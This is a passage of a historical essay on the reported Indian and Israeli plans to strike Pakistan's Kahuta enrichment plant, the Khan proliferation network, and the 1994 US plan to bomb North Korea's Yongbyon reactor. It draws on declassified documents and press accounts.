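The task force did not find a better policy. On August 29 a member of Smith's staff told him that the strategies under discussion would not stop Pakistan from getting a bomb. *Thoughts on Pakistan* (1979), which the National Security Archive has published, predicted that by 1982 India and Pakistan would each have one or a few nuclear devices "available or nearly so". It said the United States could probably discourage Pakistan from testing. But Pakistan could build a simple gun-type uranium bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another, and be reasonably confident that it would work untested.

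Preventing a test was therefore a much smaller goal than preventing a bomb, and American policy was already moving toward the smaller goal. When Shahi came to Washington in October, Smith told him that Pakistan was "entering the valley of death" because India could "utterly destroy" it. Shahi replied that a country could benefit from having a nuclear capability without ever using it. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, Vance (1979) reported "no doubt" that Pakistan was seeking nuclear explosives, though Shahi had indicated that his government had not made a final decision to complete the work. Vance had warned Shahi that an explosion would have a "devastating effect" on relations between the United States and Pakistan.

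Relations were already very bad. On November 21 a crowd burned the American embassy in Islamabad after rumors that the United States was behind an attack on the Grand Mosque in Mecca. Two Americans and two Pakistani employees died. Thornton said American relations with Pakistan were now as bad as those with any country "except perhaps Albania or North Korea".

A month later Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan's help against them. Carter offered $400 million in assistance. Zia dismissed it as "peanuts" and asked for more, including a guarantee against an Indian attack. American diplomats kept trying to block sales of sensitive technology but relaxed direct pressure on Zia. The White House asked Congress to waive sanctions for as long as Pakistan did not test a weapon. Congress refused until Ronald Reagan became president in 1981.

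By April 1980 the CIA was reporting that Pakistani officials thought Washington had become "reconciled to a Pakistani nuclear weapons capability". Work at Kahuta was progressing quickly, and Pakistan was improving the plant's defenses against air strikes.

If Oberdorfer's sources were right, American officials had dismissed covert action against Kahuta at least four months before Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, so the invasion does not explain why the United States left the plant alone in 1979. But the war gave the United States much more to lose from any later attack, because Pakistan became its main partner in supporting the Afghan resistance. The war also made milder penalties unattractive.

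In July 1982 the Reagan administration sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to tell Zia in private that Washington had "incontrovertible intelligence" about Pakistan's secret purchasing. According to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, publicity about those purchases could have jeopardized American aid, so both governments had a reason to keep them quiet. After another warning to Zia in 1984, officials were still arguing over whether to enforce their own "red lines". When an American court tried a Pakistani, Nazir Ahmed Vaid, for nuclear smuggling, an arms control official suspected that the State Department had influenced the outcome to avoid upsetting Pakistan, as Burr recounts in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (2015).

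## Indian and Israeli plans against Kahuta, and the bomb Pakistan built

Israel began warning other governments about Kahuta in the spring of 1979, while American officials were still debating their "far out options". On May 17 Prime Minister Menachem Begin wrote to Margaret Thatcher, Britain's new prime minister, that the Pakistani program "could, one day, become a mortal danger" to the people of Israel. He particularly feared that the weapons might reach Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, who was working with Pakistan. The Wilson Center's *PM Begin writes to Margaret Thatcher in 1979* (2014) describes the letter as part of a campaign to persuade Western leaders to clamp down on the program. The British Foreign Office was unimpressed, and its officials saw a chance to remind Begin that Israel also had "a part to play" in keeping nuclear weapons out of the Middle East.

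The letter is good evidence that Israel had a motive to attack Kahuta, but it is not evidence of a plan. Between 1979 and 1981 somebody attacked A. Q. Khan's suppliers in Europe, and the Pakistani government suspected the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service.

### The Indian study of 1981

India had considered attacking Pakistan's nuclear program before Israel bombed the Osirak reactor on June 7, 1981, although Pakistan Today's *India, Israel almost attacked Kahuta*, a review of the reported plans, traces India's interest in a raid to that bombing. Morarji Desai had talked of "smashing" the program in 1979. An American intelligence paper, summarized in NonPro Archive's *India and Pakistan* (2023), listed an attack on Pakistan's nuclear facilities among the steps that Indira Gandhi, prime minister again since January 1980, was prepared to take if her concerns grew much worse. Its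 information dates from May 27, eleven days before the Israeli raid.

The Indian Air Force studied an attack on Kahuta in June 1981, after acquiring Jaguar strike aircraft. W. P. S. Sidhu, an Indian security scholar, first disclosed the study in 1996. Brookings' *In 1981 Indian Air Force conducted feasibility study on attacking Kahuta* summarizes his account, in which the air force concluded that it could "attack and neutralise" the plant but feared that this would start a full-scale war. No public Indian document confirms his account, but American intelligence from the same summer fits it well.

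That intelligence appears in the CIA's *Indian Reactions to Nuclear Developments in Pakistan* (1981), an estimate that the main American intelligence agencies produced jointly in September. The agencies reported that Indian strategists had been studying military action more closely since June. In July, a senior Indian defense official had said that his government had not decided to attack but had contingency plans for a surprise attack late in 1981. India would reportedly justify the attack with border skirmishes.

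The Indians were in a hurry because the United States had offered to sell Pakistan F-16s, the aircraft Israel had used against Osirak. Once the aircraft arrived, Pakistan could bomb India's nuclear sites in retaliation for a strike, and Indian air defenses could not reliably stop it. The agencies thought October or November would be the best time for India to attack.

The agencies called Kahuta a "soft target", referring to its machinery rather than its defenses. If the centrifuges were spinning when the bombs fell, the shock would probably make them destroy themselves, and no dangerous radioactive material would escape. Pakistan would then have trouble acquiring new components and probably could not produce highly enriched uranium for several years. Thick concrete protected the equipment in Pakistan's reprocessing plants, but the agencies expected an attack to close those plants for many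 months at least. In June, State Department analysts had described Pakistan's nuclear facilities as "well-defended", the Wilson Center notes, and had judged an Indian attack unlikely partly for that reason.

The agencies' best estimate was that India would wait. Gandhi had ordered preparations for a nuclear test in the Thar Desert, and they expected her to let Pakistan test first and then answer with a more impressive explosion. Her next step would depend on whether she wanted nuclear weapons for India. If she firmly opposed them, she would probably have to destroy Pakistan's plants before it accumulated a stockpile. If she wanted them anyway, as a deterrent against China, they would also deter Pakistan. She could then wait until Pakistan was close to deploying a bomb, and an attack that might bring China into the war would make little sense. The agencies thought India would ultimately choose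 to build a superior nuclear force.

In April 1982 their representatives reviewed the estimate and saw no need for substantial changes, according to the CIA's *Draft Memorandum to Holders of SNIE 31/32-81* (1982).

### A dawn visit in Vienna

The Washington Post reported in December 1982 that Indian military advisers had proposed an attack to Gandhi that March and that she had rejected it. According to the report, which drew on American intelligence, she feared Pakistan would do equal damage to India's nuclear centers. Indian officials angrily denied that there had been any plan.

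*Deception* (2007), by the British journalists Adrian Levy and Catherine Scott-Clark, gives a more dramatic account. According to the book, the plan was at an advanced stage by February 1983, and Indian officers traveled secretly to Israel to buy electronic warfare equipment that would neutralize Kahuta's air defenses. Israel reportedly also gave India technical details of the F-16 in return for information about the Soviet-built MiG-23. The purchase is plausible, because French surface-to-air missiles ringed Kahuta by then and Pakistani fighters patrolled overhead. But the claim rests on this one book, published 24 years later.

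Levy and Scott-Clark write that India put the plan on hold that autumn after a Pakistani warning in Vienna. Munir Ahmad Khan, the chairman of Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission (no relation to A. Q. Khan), told the Indian nuclear scientist Raja Ramanna that Pakistan would attack Trombay if India hit Kahuta. Trombay, on the edge of Bombay, was the site of India's main nuclear laboratory, the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which Ramanna had directed.

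A much earlier version of this story contains no threat. In January 1983, Bhatia reported in *Islamic bomb in cold storage* that Munir Khan had knocked on Ramanna's hotel door in Vienna at dawn the previous September, during the annual IAEA meeting. Khan had an "urgent message" for Indira Gandhi that "all we want is peace". Ramanna was dumbfounded but agreed to pass it on, and later told colleagues that Khan should have used political channels.

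The two men could have met at both annual meetings, with Khan offering peace in 1982 and threatening Trombay in 1983. Or they may have met only once, and people who retold the story may have moved it by a year and made the message harsher. Bhatia wrote within months, but he also heard the story second-hand, and an Indian scientist might have preferred to tell colleagues about a plea for peace rather than a threat. Gandhi would have learned from either version that Pakistan was expecting an attack.

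India was aware of the danger before Khan's supposed threat. Indian defense officials were worried about attacks on their nuclear facilities in the summer of 1981, and in December 1982 the Washington Post gave fear of retaliation as Gandhi's reason for holding back. If Khan did make the threat, he confirmed a fear that had restrained her for at least a year.

### The Israeli offer

In most accounts of a joint operation, Israeli aircraft would have used Jamnagar, an air base in western India. The detail first appeared in an account of a politician's inquiry rather than a military plan. In November 1982 Subramanian Swamy, a right-wing member of the Indian parliament, returned from Jerusalem, where he had asked Israeli defense experts whether they would consider a strike on Pakistan like the one on Iraq. Bhatia reported that they said "Yes," if India provided refueling facilities at Jamnagar.

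This was a conversation between an opposition politician and some unnamed experts, but later accounts describe a planned operation. Levy and Scott-Clark write that after India put its own plan on hold, Israel offered to carry out the raid, launching jets from Jamnagar and refueling them at a second base in northern India. Bharat Karnad, an Indian strategist, adds that the aircraft were to fly along the Himalayas to avoid early radar detection. The geography makes sense, since Israeli fighters could not have reached Kahuta from home without refueling. But anyone could have worked that out from a map, so the agreement between the accounts does not show that they share a well-informed source.

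The Press' *Pakistan reactor was bomb target* (1987) gave another version, which the *Jerusalem Post* had obtained from unnamed analysts in London. They said Israel had proposed a joint attack three times and India had refused each time. They also said the Indian Air Force could not bomb Kahuta accurately enough to be sure of destroying it, but American intelligence had written in 1981 that India's ability to carry out an attack was "not in question". The report is clearly wrong on at least one point, because it repeats a claim that Jonathan Pollard, an American who spied for Israel, supplied satellite photographs for the 1981 Osirak raid, although he did not begin spying until 1984.

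Levy and Scott-Clark claim that Gandhi approved the Israeli-led raid in March 1984. They say she called it off, over the protests of Indian and Israeli military planners, after the CIA told Zia about it and the State Department warned India that "the US will be responsive if India persists".

They have better evidence for the American tip-off than for the approval. They quote General K. M. Arif, then the vice chief of Pakistan's army staff: "Our friends let us know what the Israelis and Indians intended to do". Pakistan then let the Indians and Israelis know how it would respond. Arif was senior enough to have received such a message, but he could not have known from it what Gandhi had signed.

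### The alarm of September 1984

On August 6, 1984, a CIA officer responsible for warning of crises told the agency's director that an Indian attack was "a near-term possibility". Indian leaders believed that Pakistan already had enough fissile material for a bomb, but the CIA estimated that Pakistan would need at least two more years to produce a significant quantity. The officer expected Pakistan to answer an attack by striking India's nuclear facilities, and thought full-scale war would probably follow.

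The warning became public within weeks, when ABC News reported on September 13 that some senators were alarmed about a possible Indian attack. Two days later the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had told a Senate committee that some of Gandhi's senior aides had that year recommended attacking Kahuta. The CIA attributed this to a "sensitive intelligence source". Administration officials said that Gandhi had resisted the advice and that a strike remained unlikely. Others told the *Washington Post* that the ABC report was "alarmist".

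In *Was This Intelligence Source Silenced by Media Exposure?*, Irvine blamed talkative senators and the press for the loss of that source. In January 1985 the Indian government arrested officials in the prime minister's office and elsewhere for passing secrets to foreigners, and France recalled a military attaché. The *Hindustan Times* reported that the American news stories about Kahuta had first made investigators suspicious. The arrests make it more believable that somebody close to Gandhi passed on the aides' advice, though nobody has shown publicly that one of the arrested officials was the source.

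President Reagan wrote to Zia on September 12 about Pakistan's uranium enrichment. Burr published the letter with draft talking points for Deane Hinton, the American ambassador who was to deliver it. Hinton was to say that India was "likely" to take military action against the program "at some point". The United States would be ready to "discourage or help deter" an attack as Pakistan moved toward accepting international safeguards. This was a considerable offer, since Pakistan had no American guarantee against India.

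According to Pakistan Today, Hinton told Zia on September 16 that the United States would notify Pakistan immediately if it saw signs of Indian preparations. Business Recorder, another Pakistani newspaper, also reported that Hinton conveyed the talking points. Burr, however, writes that it "remains to be learned" whether Hinton made the offer of help, and he does not mention a promise to notify Zia in his summary of the talking points. When American senators visited Islamabad in November, Pakistan's foreign secretary said that Hinton had "mentioned" a nuclear umbrella, but Hinton, who was in the room, denied it.

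On September 22 a foreign source, whom Pakistani officials later took to be the CIA's deputy director, reportedly warned them that an Indian air strike was possible. Pakistan Today dates the ABC broadcast to the same day, nine days after it aired, so its chronology for that month is not fully reliable. Pakistan strengthened its defenses around Kahuta, which K. Subrahmanyam, a leading Indian strategist, took as proof "that our covert intentions to hit Kahuta were not secret anymore".

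Gandhi's bodyguards assassinated her on October 31. The CIA still judged at about that time that India could stop Pakistan from producing nuclear weapons "for several years", according to an assessment quoted in Swarajya's *India Could've Destroyed Pakistan's Nuclear Plants With Its Superior Air Power*.

### Did Gandhi approve a raid?

In November 2025 Richard Barlow, a former CIA analyst who had worked on Pakistan's program, told the Indian news agency ANI that the joint operation "never happened, it was just talk", and called it a shame that Gandhi had not approved it. Business Today's *'Would've solved a lot of...'* (2025) presented his remarks in its headline as a former CIA officer's confirmation that Gandhi had blocked an Indian-Israeli strike.

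Barlow could not confirm the plan firsthand, because he rejoined the government in 1985, after its supposed approval and cancellation. Business Today reported that he knew of it only from others, and he said himself that he had never looked into it closely. According to The Jerusalem Post, he also told ANI that Reagan would have been furious with Begin, because a raid would have interfered with the war in Afghanistan. But Begin had left office in October 1983, five months before Gandhi is supposed to have approved the raid. Barlow may have been thinking of an earlier proposal or conflating several.

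| Published | What Gandhi's government did | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| December 1982 | Rejected a proposal made by military advisers in March 1982 | *Washington Post*, drawing on American intelligence |
| September 1984 | Resisted a recommendation made by senior aides that year | American officials, after a CIA briefing |
| February 1987 | Refused three Israeli proposals, at unstated dates | Unnamed analysts in London, in The Press |
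| 2007 | Approved an Israeli-led raid in March 1984, then cancelled it | Levy and Scott-Clark, as reported by Dawn |
| November 2025 | Did not approve a joint raid | Barlow, from hearsay |

Only Levy and Scott-Clark say that Gandhi approved an attack. Karnad accepts that there was a joint plan but says she vetoed it. The September 1984 account deserves the most weight because it dates from the same year and comes from a source the CIA took seriously. Gandhi could still have approved an attack in March and withdrawn her approval by September, but the account makes this less likely, since officials describing her aides' advice would have had good reason to mention that she had first accepted it. The evidence supports the claims that the Indian military made contingency plans and that Gandhi received repeated proposals, but it does not establish that she ever ordered a raid.

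### Why India held back

Fear of retaliation against Trombay is the best-supported explanation. It appears in American intelligence from 1981, in the press in 1982 and in later recollections by people connected with the Indian Air Force. An attack on Trombay could also have done more harm than one on Kahuta. Bombs on Kahuta would have wrecked centrifuges and released uranium compounds, which are toxic but only weakly radioactive. Trombay had a working research reactor and a reprocessing plant, and it was in Bombay, a city of more than eight million people.

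A 1981 briefing by the US Lawrence Livermore laboratory, described by the National Security Archive (2025), examined an Indian attack on Pakistan's power reactor near Karachi. If a bomb breached the reactor, enough iodine-131 might escape to cause "heavy casualties" from thyroid cancer. The reactor at Trombay was much smaller, so the Livermore result cannot simply be applied to Bombay, but the kind of danger was the same. State Department analysts wrote in February 1984 that the risk of spreading "deadly radiation poisoning" was one reason to think an Indian attack unlikely.

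India had less reason to fear losing a wider war. The American agencies thought in 1981 that Pakistan would need outside help to avoid defeat. But China might have intervened, and the United States would have had to choose between joining the war and letting a partner lose. Muslim oil producers might also have imposed an embargo on India.

American pressure is harder to document. The clearest evidence for a warning to India is the "responsive" sentence in Levy and Scott-Clark's book. Hinton used the same word when a questioner in Lahore asked whether the United States could save Pakistan from an attack. According to a press account kept in the CIA's files, *U.S. Official Holds Talks in India on Aid Row*, he declined to give a categorical assurance but said that his country would want to be "responsive very quickly to contingencies from the west", apparently meaning Soviet forces in Afghanistan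 rather than India, which lies to the east. The sentence in the book may come from a separate diplomatic message or be a garbled memory of remarks like these.

The United States probably did more to prevent an attack by alerting Pakistan than by threatening India. Once Zia knew of the danger, he could strengthen Kahuta's defenses and prepare to retaliate, and Indian pilots would have lost the advantage of surprise. American officials were trying to stop Pakistan's nuclear program, but they alerted its government because they needed its help in Afghanistan.

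### The agreement not to attack

In December 1985 Zia visited Delhi and agreed with Rajiv Gandhi, who had succeeded his mother, that their countries would not attack each other's nuclear installations. NonPro Archive's *Results of Gandhi-Zia Meeting in Delhi* (2023) describes the promise as part of a wider program of talks on trade, borders and a no-war pact. The larger agreements did not follow, but on December 31, 1988, Indian and Pakistani officials signed the nuclear promise as a treaty, with Gandhi and Pakistan's new prime minister, Benazir Bhutto, present. It took effect in January 1991.

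Each country promises not to destroy or damage the other's nuclear installations, and not to help or encourage anyone else to do so. The promise not to help others would have covered an Israeli raid from Jamnagar. The protected sites include reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of radioactive material. The two governments have exchanged lists of their sites every January since 1992. They do not inspect each other's sites, so each depends on the other to declare them. In the first exchange, each reportedly suspected the other of leaving out an enrichment plant.

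The agreement suited both governments because each already had nuclear sites that the other could attack. It took effect after Pakistan had become able to make nuclear weapons, too late to protect Kahuta in the years when an attack might have kept Pakistan from building a bomb. An Indian raid at that point would have risked nuclear retaliation as well as an air attack on Trombay.

Its hardest test came in May 2025, when India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, and the two countries fought for four days. The Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* describes this as the third crisis since 2016 in which India responded to terrorism with more force than before. On May 10 India struck Pakistani air bases, including one at Sargodha, near the Kirana Hills, where many analysts believe Pakistan has stored nuclear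 weapons. Rumors spread that India had also hit the hills. Air Marshal A. K. Bharti of the Indian Air Force denied it, and the IAEA said that no radiation had leaked from any nuclear facility in Pakistan.

The agreement therefore appears to have held, although the absence of a leak does not prove that no missile landed near a sensitive site. India also had little to gain from breaking it, because damaging Kahuta in 2025 would not have removed the weapons Pakistan already had.

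### Pakistan's arsenal

By June 1981, State Department analysts believed that Pakistan could "probably" make a workable device if it had enough fissile material, which they did not expect Kahuta to produce until 1983. China helped with the weapon's design. In 1982 Vernon Walters, Reagan's envoy, showed Zia drawings of Chinese-influenced bomb designs that American intelligence had obtained. Zia answered that Pakistan was doing "nothing" in the nuclear weapons field.

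| Date | Evidence that Pakistan could build a bomb |
|---|---|
| 1983–84 | Former Pakistani officials later say the country had a device, by 1984 one that a C-130 transport plane could carry |
| December 1985 | An intelligence source tells the United States that Pakistan "produced an atomic weapon in early October" |
| June 1986 | An American arms control chief writes that Kahuta is enriching uranium highly enough for "one or more nuclear devices" |
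| January 1987 | A. Q. Khan tells an Indian journalist that Pakistan has the bomb |

The Pakistani claims may be a year or two early, since American agencies did not think Kahuta had produced enough material for a core by then. By 1986 the American evidence was strong, and India had lost, or was about to lose, its chance to attack before Pakistan had a bomb.

Khan gave his interview during a military crisis set off by a large Indian exercise near the border. "What the CIA has been saying about our possessing the bomb is correct," he told Kuldip Nayar, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Embarrassed Pakistani officials had him call the published interview "false and concocted". Both the claim and the denial were useful to Pakistan, which wanted India to believe that it had the bomb but could receive American aid only if Reagan certified to Congress every year that it did not.

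Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, made that certification until 1989. In October 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, Bush declined to make it again. American aid stopped, but Pakistan kept building nuclear weapons.

India tested nuclear weapons on May 11 and 13, 1998, and Pakistan responded on May 28 with tests in the Chagai hills of Balochistan. Sagan (2001) describes many analysts' hope that nuclear weapons would make another war much less likely, and argues against it. The early evidence supported Sagan. Joeck (2008) points out in *The Indo-Pakistani Nuclear Confrontation* that India and Pakistan fought a short war in 1999, a year after the tests. But neither that war nor the fighting in 2025 grew to the scale of the 1971 war, so nuclear weapons may have limited the fighting even though they did not prevent it.

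Pakistan had an estimated 130 to 140 warheads in 2016, when Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris thought the total might reach 220 to 250 by 2025. SIPRI's estimate for January 2025 was only about 170, slightly fewer than India's 180. Pakistan's longest-range missile, the Shaheen-III, can reach all of mainland India, and a short-range missile called Nasr is meant for use against Indian troops on the battlefield. In the early 1980s, Pakistan depended on Kahuta for fissile material. It no longer does, because four reactors now produce plutonium for the program.

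### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan had built a network of suppliers and middlemen to equip Kahuta, and from the late 1980s he used it to sell as well as to buy. His first customer was Iran, whose officials obtained centrifuge drawings and sample parts from his associates in Dubai in 1987 and bought more components in the 1990s. Iran's workshops learned to copy a Pakistani centrifuge that Khan had developed from the designs he took from the Netherlands.

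Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, wrote in his 2006 memoir that North Korea had received nearly two dozen centrifuges. The North had sold Pakistan medium-range missiles in the 1990s, and many analysts suspect that the centrifuges were part of the payment. Pakistan's government has always denied this.

Libya bought the most. Starting in 1997 it ordered a complete enrichment plant, with parts for thousands of centrifuges, and also received drawings of a nuclear bomb. In October 2003 American and British intelligence had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to Italy. Qaddafi gave up his nuclear program two months later. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and said he had acted without the government's approval. Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Historians still disagree about how much Pakistan's generals knew, and the generals may have known more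 about sales to some customers than to others.

These sales were a consequence of leaving Kahuta alone, and some people had partly foreseen them. Begin named Libya as a danger in 1979, eighteen years before Qaddafi placed his order. In November 1982 George Shultz, the American secretary of state, warned Reagan that Pakistan might pass nuclear technology to "unstable Arab countries". Begin and Shultz were both thinking of a Pakistani government that would help fellow Muslim states. Neither seems to have foreseen a scientist with his own suppliers, or a customer like North Korea.

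The Jerusalem Post wrote in 2025 that the joint raid was meant to keep Pakistan from spreading nuclear weapons, "particularly to Iran". This is probably hindsight. Khan's first known sale to Iran came after the last reported plan for a raid, and in the early 1980s Israel was secretly selling Iran weapons for its war against Iraq. For India, the danger was that Pakistan itself would have a bomb. The released accounts contain no sign that Gandhi or her advisers considered the risk that Pakistan would sell the technology to others.

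## The plan to bomb Yongbyon, 1994

North Korea built its first nuclear program around plutonium, which gave an attacker an easier target than Kahuta. The known plants stood together at Yongbyon, about 90 kilometers north of Pyongyang, and international inspectors had been inside them. The main reactor used graphite and natural uranium. Officials called it the five-megawatt reactor after its electrical output, but it produced about 25 megawatts of heat. A reprocessing plant stood nearby, and North Korea was building two much larger reactors.

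Robert Gallucci, the State Department official who had photographed Kahuta in 1979, was the chief American negotiator with North Korea. At a 2003 meeting of former officials, he estimated that the North Korean program, if finished, could have produced at least 30 bombs a year (Nautilus Institute, *Nuclear Confrontation with North Korea*, 2003).

### The dispute with the inspectors

North Korea joined the Nonproliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. President George H. W. Bush helped bring this about in September 1991 by announcing that he was withdrawing American tactical nuclear weapons from the field, including those in South Korea. That December the two Koreas agreed to forgo nuclear weapons, reprocessing and enrichment.

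*Engaging North Korea* (Wampler 2017), a collection of declassified documents, shows that Bush's officials suspected North Korea of negotiating in bad faith. Early in 1992 they discussed which "nooses" they could tighten if it stalled. But they had already set aside the use of force. In late 1991 Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, had told South Korean and Japanese leaders that they should not consider "military measures", because such talk could endanger the diplomacy. His objection was about timing and would have been much weaker if the diplomacy had failed.

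The inspectors soon found evidence that North Korea had lied about its past nuclear work. It had taken some fuel out of the reactor in 1989, and it appeared to have separated more plutonium than it had declared. Ashton Carter, an assistant secretary of defense in 1994, wrote in *The Korean Nuclear Crisis* (Harvard Magazine, 2003) that the undeclared plutonium could have been enough for one or two bombs.

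In Frontline's *robert gallucci* (2003), an interview for American public television, Gallucci described two ways to investigate past activity at Yongbyon. Inspectors could analyze radioactive waste at two suspected sites there, or they could reconstruct the reactor's history from the fuel still inside it. A fuel rod's composition changes with time in the reactor, so if inspectors tagged the rods as they came out and recorded where each had been, they could work out whether North Korea had replaced much of the fuel in 1989. North Korea refused to open the waste sites and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

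Gallucci then began talks with Kang Sok-ju, North Korea's vice foreign minister, who told him, "You wish to strangle us." In July 1993 one of them (they disagree about which) suggested that North Korea give up its graphite reactors in exchange for modern light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making weapons. The United States took more than a year to turn the idea into a proposal, partly because somebody would have to pay five or six billion dollars for the new reactors.

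### The fuel comes out

In May 1994 North Korea began unloading fuel rods from the reactor. The United States had warned it not to do this without letting inspectors tag the rods. The North Koreans refused and shuffled the rods as they moved them to a storage pond, so that nobody could reconstruct where each had been. Gallucci recalled Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, telling the UN Security Council that the North Koreans had destroyed history. The United States broke off the talks.

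The rods also contained a large amount of new plutonium. By the Office of Technology Assessment's rule of thumb, a reactor that gives off 25 megawatts of heat makes about 25 grams of plutonium a day. If it runs 90 percent of the time for four years, it yields

25 × 0.9 × 365 × 4 ≈ 33,000 grams,

or about 33 kilograms, and most of the fuel had been in the reactor for at least that long. American officials usually spoke of enough for five or six bombs, which works out at roughly six kilograms each. By the IAEA's more generous measure of 8 kilograms, it would have been enough for four.

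North Korea only had to let the fuel cool and put it through the reprocessing plant. Ashton Carter and William Perry, the secretary of defense at the time, later wrote that this would have given it enough plutonium for about six bombs "in a few months" (quoted in Dawn's *Clinton almost attacked N.Korea*).

The IAEA's inspectors were still at Yongbyon, although both men also recalled that North Korea had by then expelled them. In a telephone call on June 22, President Bill Clinton told South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, that North Korea would let the IAEA "keep its inspectors and monitoring equipment in place". The transcript is in the Clinton Presidential Library's *Memcon w/ Pres Kim of South Korea 14 Jul* (2026). North Korea had blocked the inspectors' most important work, but they would probably have noticed if anyone had started moving the fuel.

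### How the strike would have worked

Perry had ordered a plan to destroy Yongbyon with conventional weapons. It relied on cruise missiles and F-117 stealth aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn't go to war* (2017). Ashton Carter, who worked on the plan, said in Frontline's *ashton carter* (2003) that the planners studied the reactor, the plant that made its fuel, the reprocessing plant and the reactors under construction, and worked out where a precision weapon would have to land to destroy each one.

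The planners' main technical worry was that the reactor's graphite could catch fire, as it did at Chernobyl in 1986, and the smoke could carry radioactive material far downwind. Ashton Carter wrote that the planners were confident they could destroy the reactor without this happening, even while it was running. In 1963 American planners had considered a running reactor in China off limits, but they did not have precision weapons. Carter did not explain publicly how the attackers would have prevented a fire, so outsiders cannot check his claim.

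He also wrote that the strike would "collapse the reactor and entomb the plutonium". This describes an attack made before the fuel was removed from the reactor. By June the plutonium was in the storage pond, so destroying the empty reactor would not have buried it. The attackers would also have had to hit the pond before North Korea moved the fuel rods. Carter seems to have thought this possible, because he warned in 2003 that the North Koreans might already have trucked the fuel somewhere an airstrike could no longer entomb it.

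The planners expected a strike to set the program back "many years". Gallucci said that nobody thought using force would stop the program, and that the idea was to hurt North Korea enough to bring it back to the negotiating table. A strike would have missed any plutonium from 1989, since nobody outside North Korea knew where it was. American intelligence agencies thought it more likely than not that North Korea already had one or two bombs.

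Perry and General Gary Luck, who commanded American forces in Korea, were more concerned about North Korea's conventional forces than about those bombs. Luck advised that the bombs might "add to the carnage, but not change the eventual result", according to Perry's memoir, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *History lesson*. North Korea had about a million soldiers near the border and thousands of artillery pieces trained on Seoul, whose suburbs begin only a few miles from the border.

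The United States had faced this difficulty in Korea before. After North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, Henry Kissinger concluded that "the trick in any action taken would be to preclude a counter blow", according to minutes in Wampler's *The United States and the North Korea Nuclear Threat* (2019). Ashton Carter hoped to do this by having the United States warn North Korea before the strike that its government would not survive the war if it responded by attacking the South. But he admitted that nobody could promise the president this would work.

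Carter nevertheless thought it worth risking war to keep North Korea from becoming a nuclear power. In Frontline's *william perry* (2003), Perry said he had been willing to risk a war but not to start one. He had no doubt that the strike would succeed, but he thought it "quite likely" that North Korea would respond with military action, possibly an invasion.

### The casualty estimate

The best-known estimate for such a war is 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops killed or wounded in the first three months, not counting North Korean or civilian losses. The journalist Don Oberdorfer published the figures in *The Two Koreas* (1997). He wrote that Perry, Luck and General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave them to Clinton on May 19, 1994.

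Clinton's memoir confirms that he received such a briefing that month, though the memoir apparently places it in early May. *S. Korean presidential contender claims N. Korea wouldn't have nukes* (2021), an article in the South Korean newspaper Hankyoreh, quotes Clinton as calling the briefing "a sobering estimate of the staggering losses" that both sides would suffer if war broke out. The newspaper gives different figures, which it attributes to a report by the Joint Chiefs.

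| Account | What it counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Oberdorfer (1997) | Soldiers killed or wounded in the first three months | 52,000 American, 490,000 South Korean |
| Hankyoreh (2021) | People killed or injured in an all-out war | 30,000 American and 450,000 South Korean soldiers, and a million civilians around Seoul |
| Ashton Carter in Frontline (2003) | Deaths on all sides | "Many, many tens of thousands" |
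| Ashton Carter in Harvard Magazine (2003) | Casualties on all sides | Possibly "hundreds of thousands" |

All these figures describe a general war in Korea, whatever started it. Bombing Yongbyon would itself have killed far fewer people, and North Korea might not have responded, though people sometimes quote the first pair as the toll of the bombing. To compare it with the alternatives, Clinton would also have needed an estimate of how likely the strike was to start a war, and none of the published accounts gives one. Even at a one-in-ten chance, the expected toll would have been about 54,000 American and South Korean soldiers killed or wounded.

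The estimate also counted against milder measures, because North Korea had called sanctions an act of war. Kang had explained to Gallucci that North Korea would treat UN sanctions as a breach of the 1953 armistice, since the United Nations had fought against it in the Korean War and no peace treaty had followed. North Korean officials also threatened to turn Seoul into what Perry remembered as "a sea of flames".

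### The meeting of June 16

By early June the United States was collecting votes in the Security Council for sanctions. On June 16 Clinton met his senior advisers in the White House Cabinet Room to decide what military preparations should accompany the sanctions.

Perry recommended sending substantial reinforcements to South Korea before sanctions began. He and the commanders were sure they could defeat an invasion, but he thought better preparation would greatly reduce the casualties. He laid out three options, which Oberdorfer describes as ranging from about 2,000 support troops, who would prepare for a larger force, to tens of thousands of soldiers. Perry favored the middle option of more than 10,000 troops, with additional combat aircraft and a second aircraft carrier group.

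Perry's three options did not include an attack on Yongbyon. Gallucci, who was in the room, said that Perry presented them "not as a method of going to war with the North" but to prepare for its possible reaction to sanctions. According to the Washington Examiner, Perry was explaining the American plan for defending South Korea when an aide called Gallucci out to the telephone.

Jimmy Carter, whose own administration had struggled with Kahuta, was calling from Pyongyang. The former president had gone there on an unofficial visit to see Kim Il Sung, North Korea's 82-year-old leader. He told Gallucci that Kim would freeze the nuclear program if talks resumed. As Perry remembered the message, Kim also wanted a light-water reactor. Carter added that he was about to announce the terms on CNN.

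This annoyed several people in the room, because Carter had negotiated without authority and was about to limit Clinton's choices in public. But Clinton did not reject the offer. He had some of his advisers draft a reply with stricter terms. Carter had obtained a promise not to separate plutonium from the existing fuel. The advisers added that North Korea must not refuel and restart the reactor, which would have produced more plutonium during the talks. The North Koreans quickly agreed, and on June 22 Clinton told Kim Young-sam that the United States was ready for a new round of talks.

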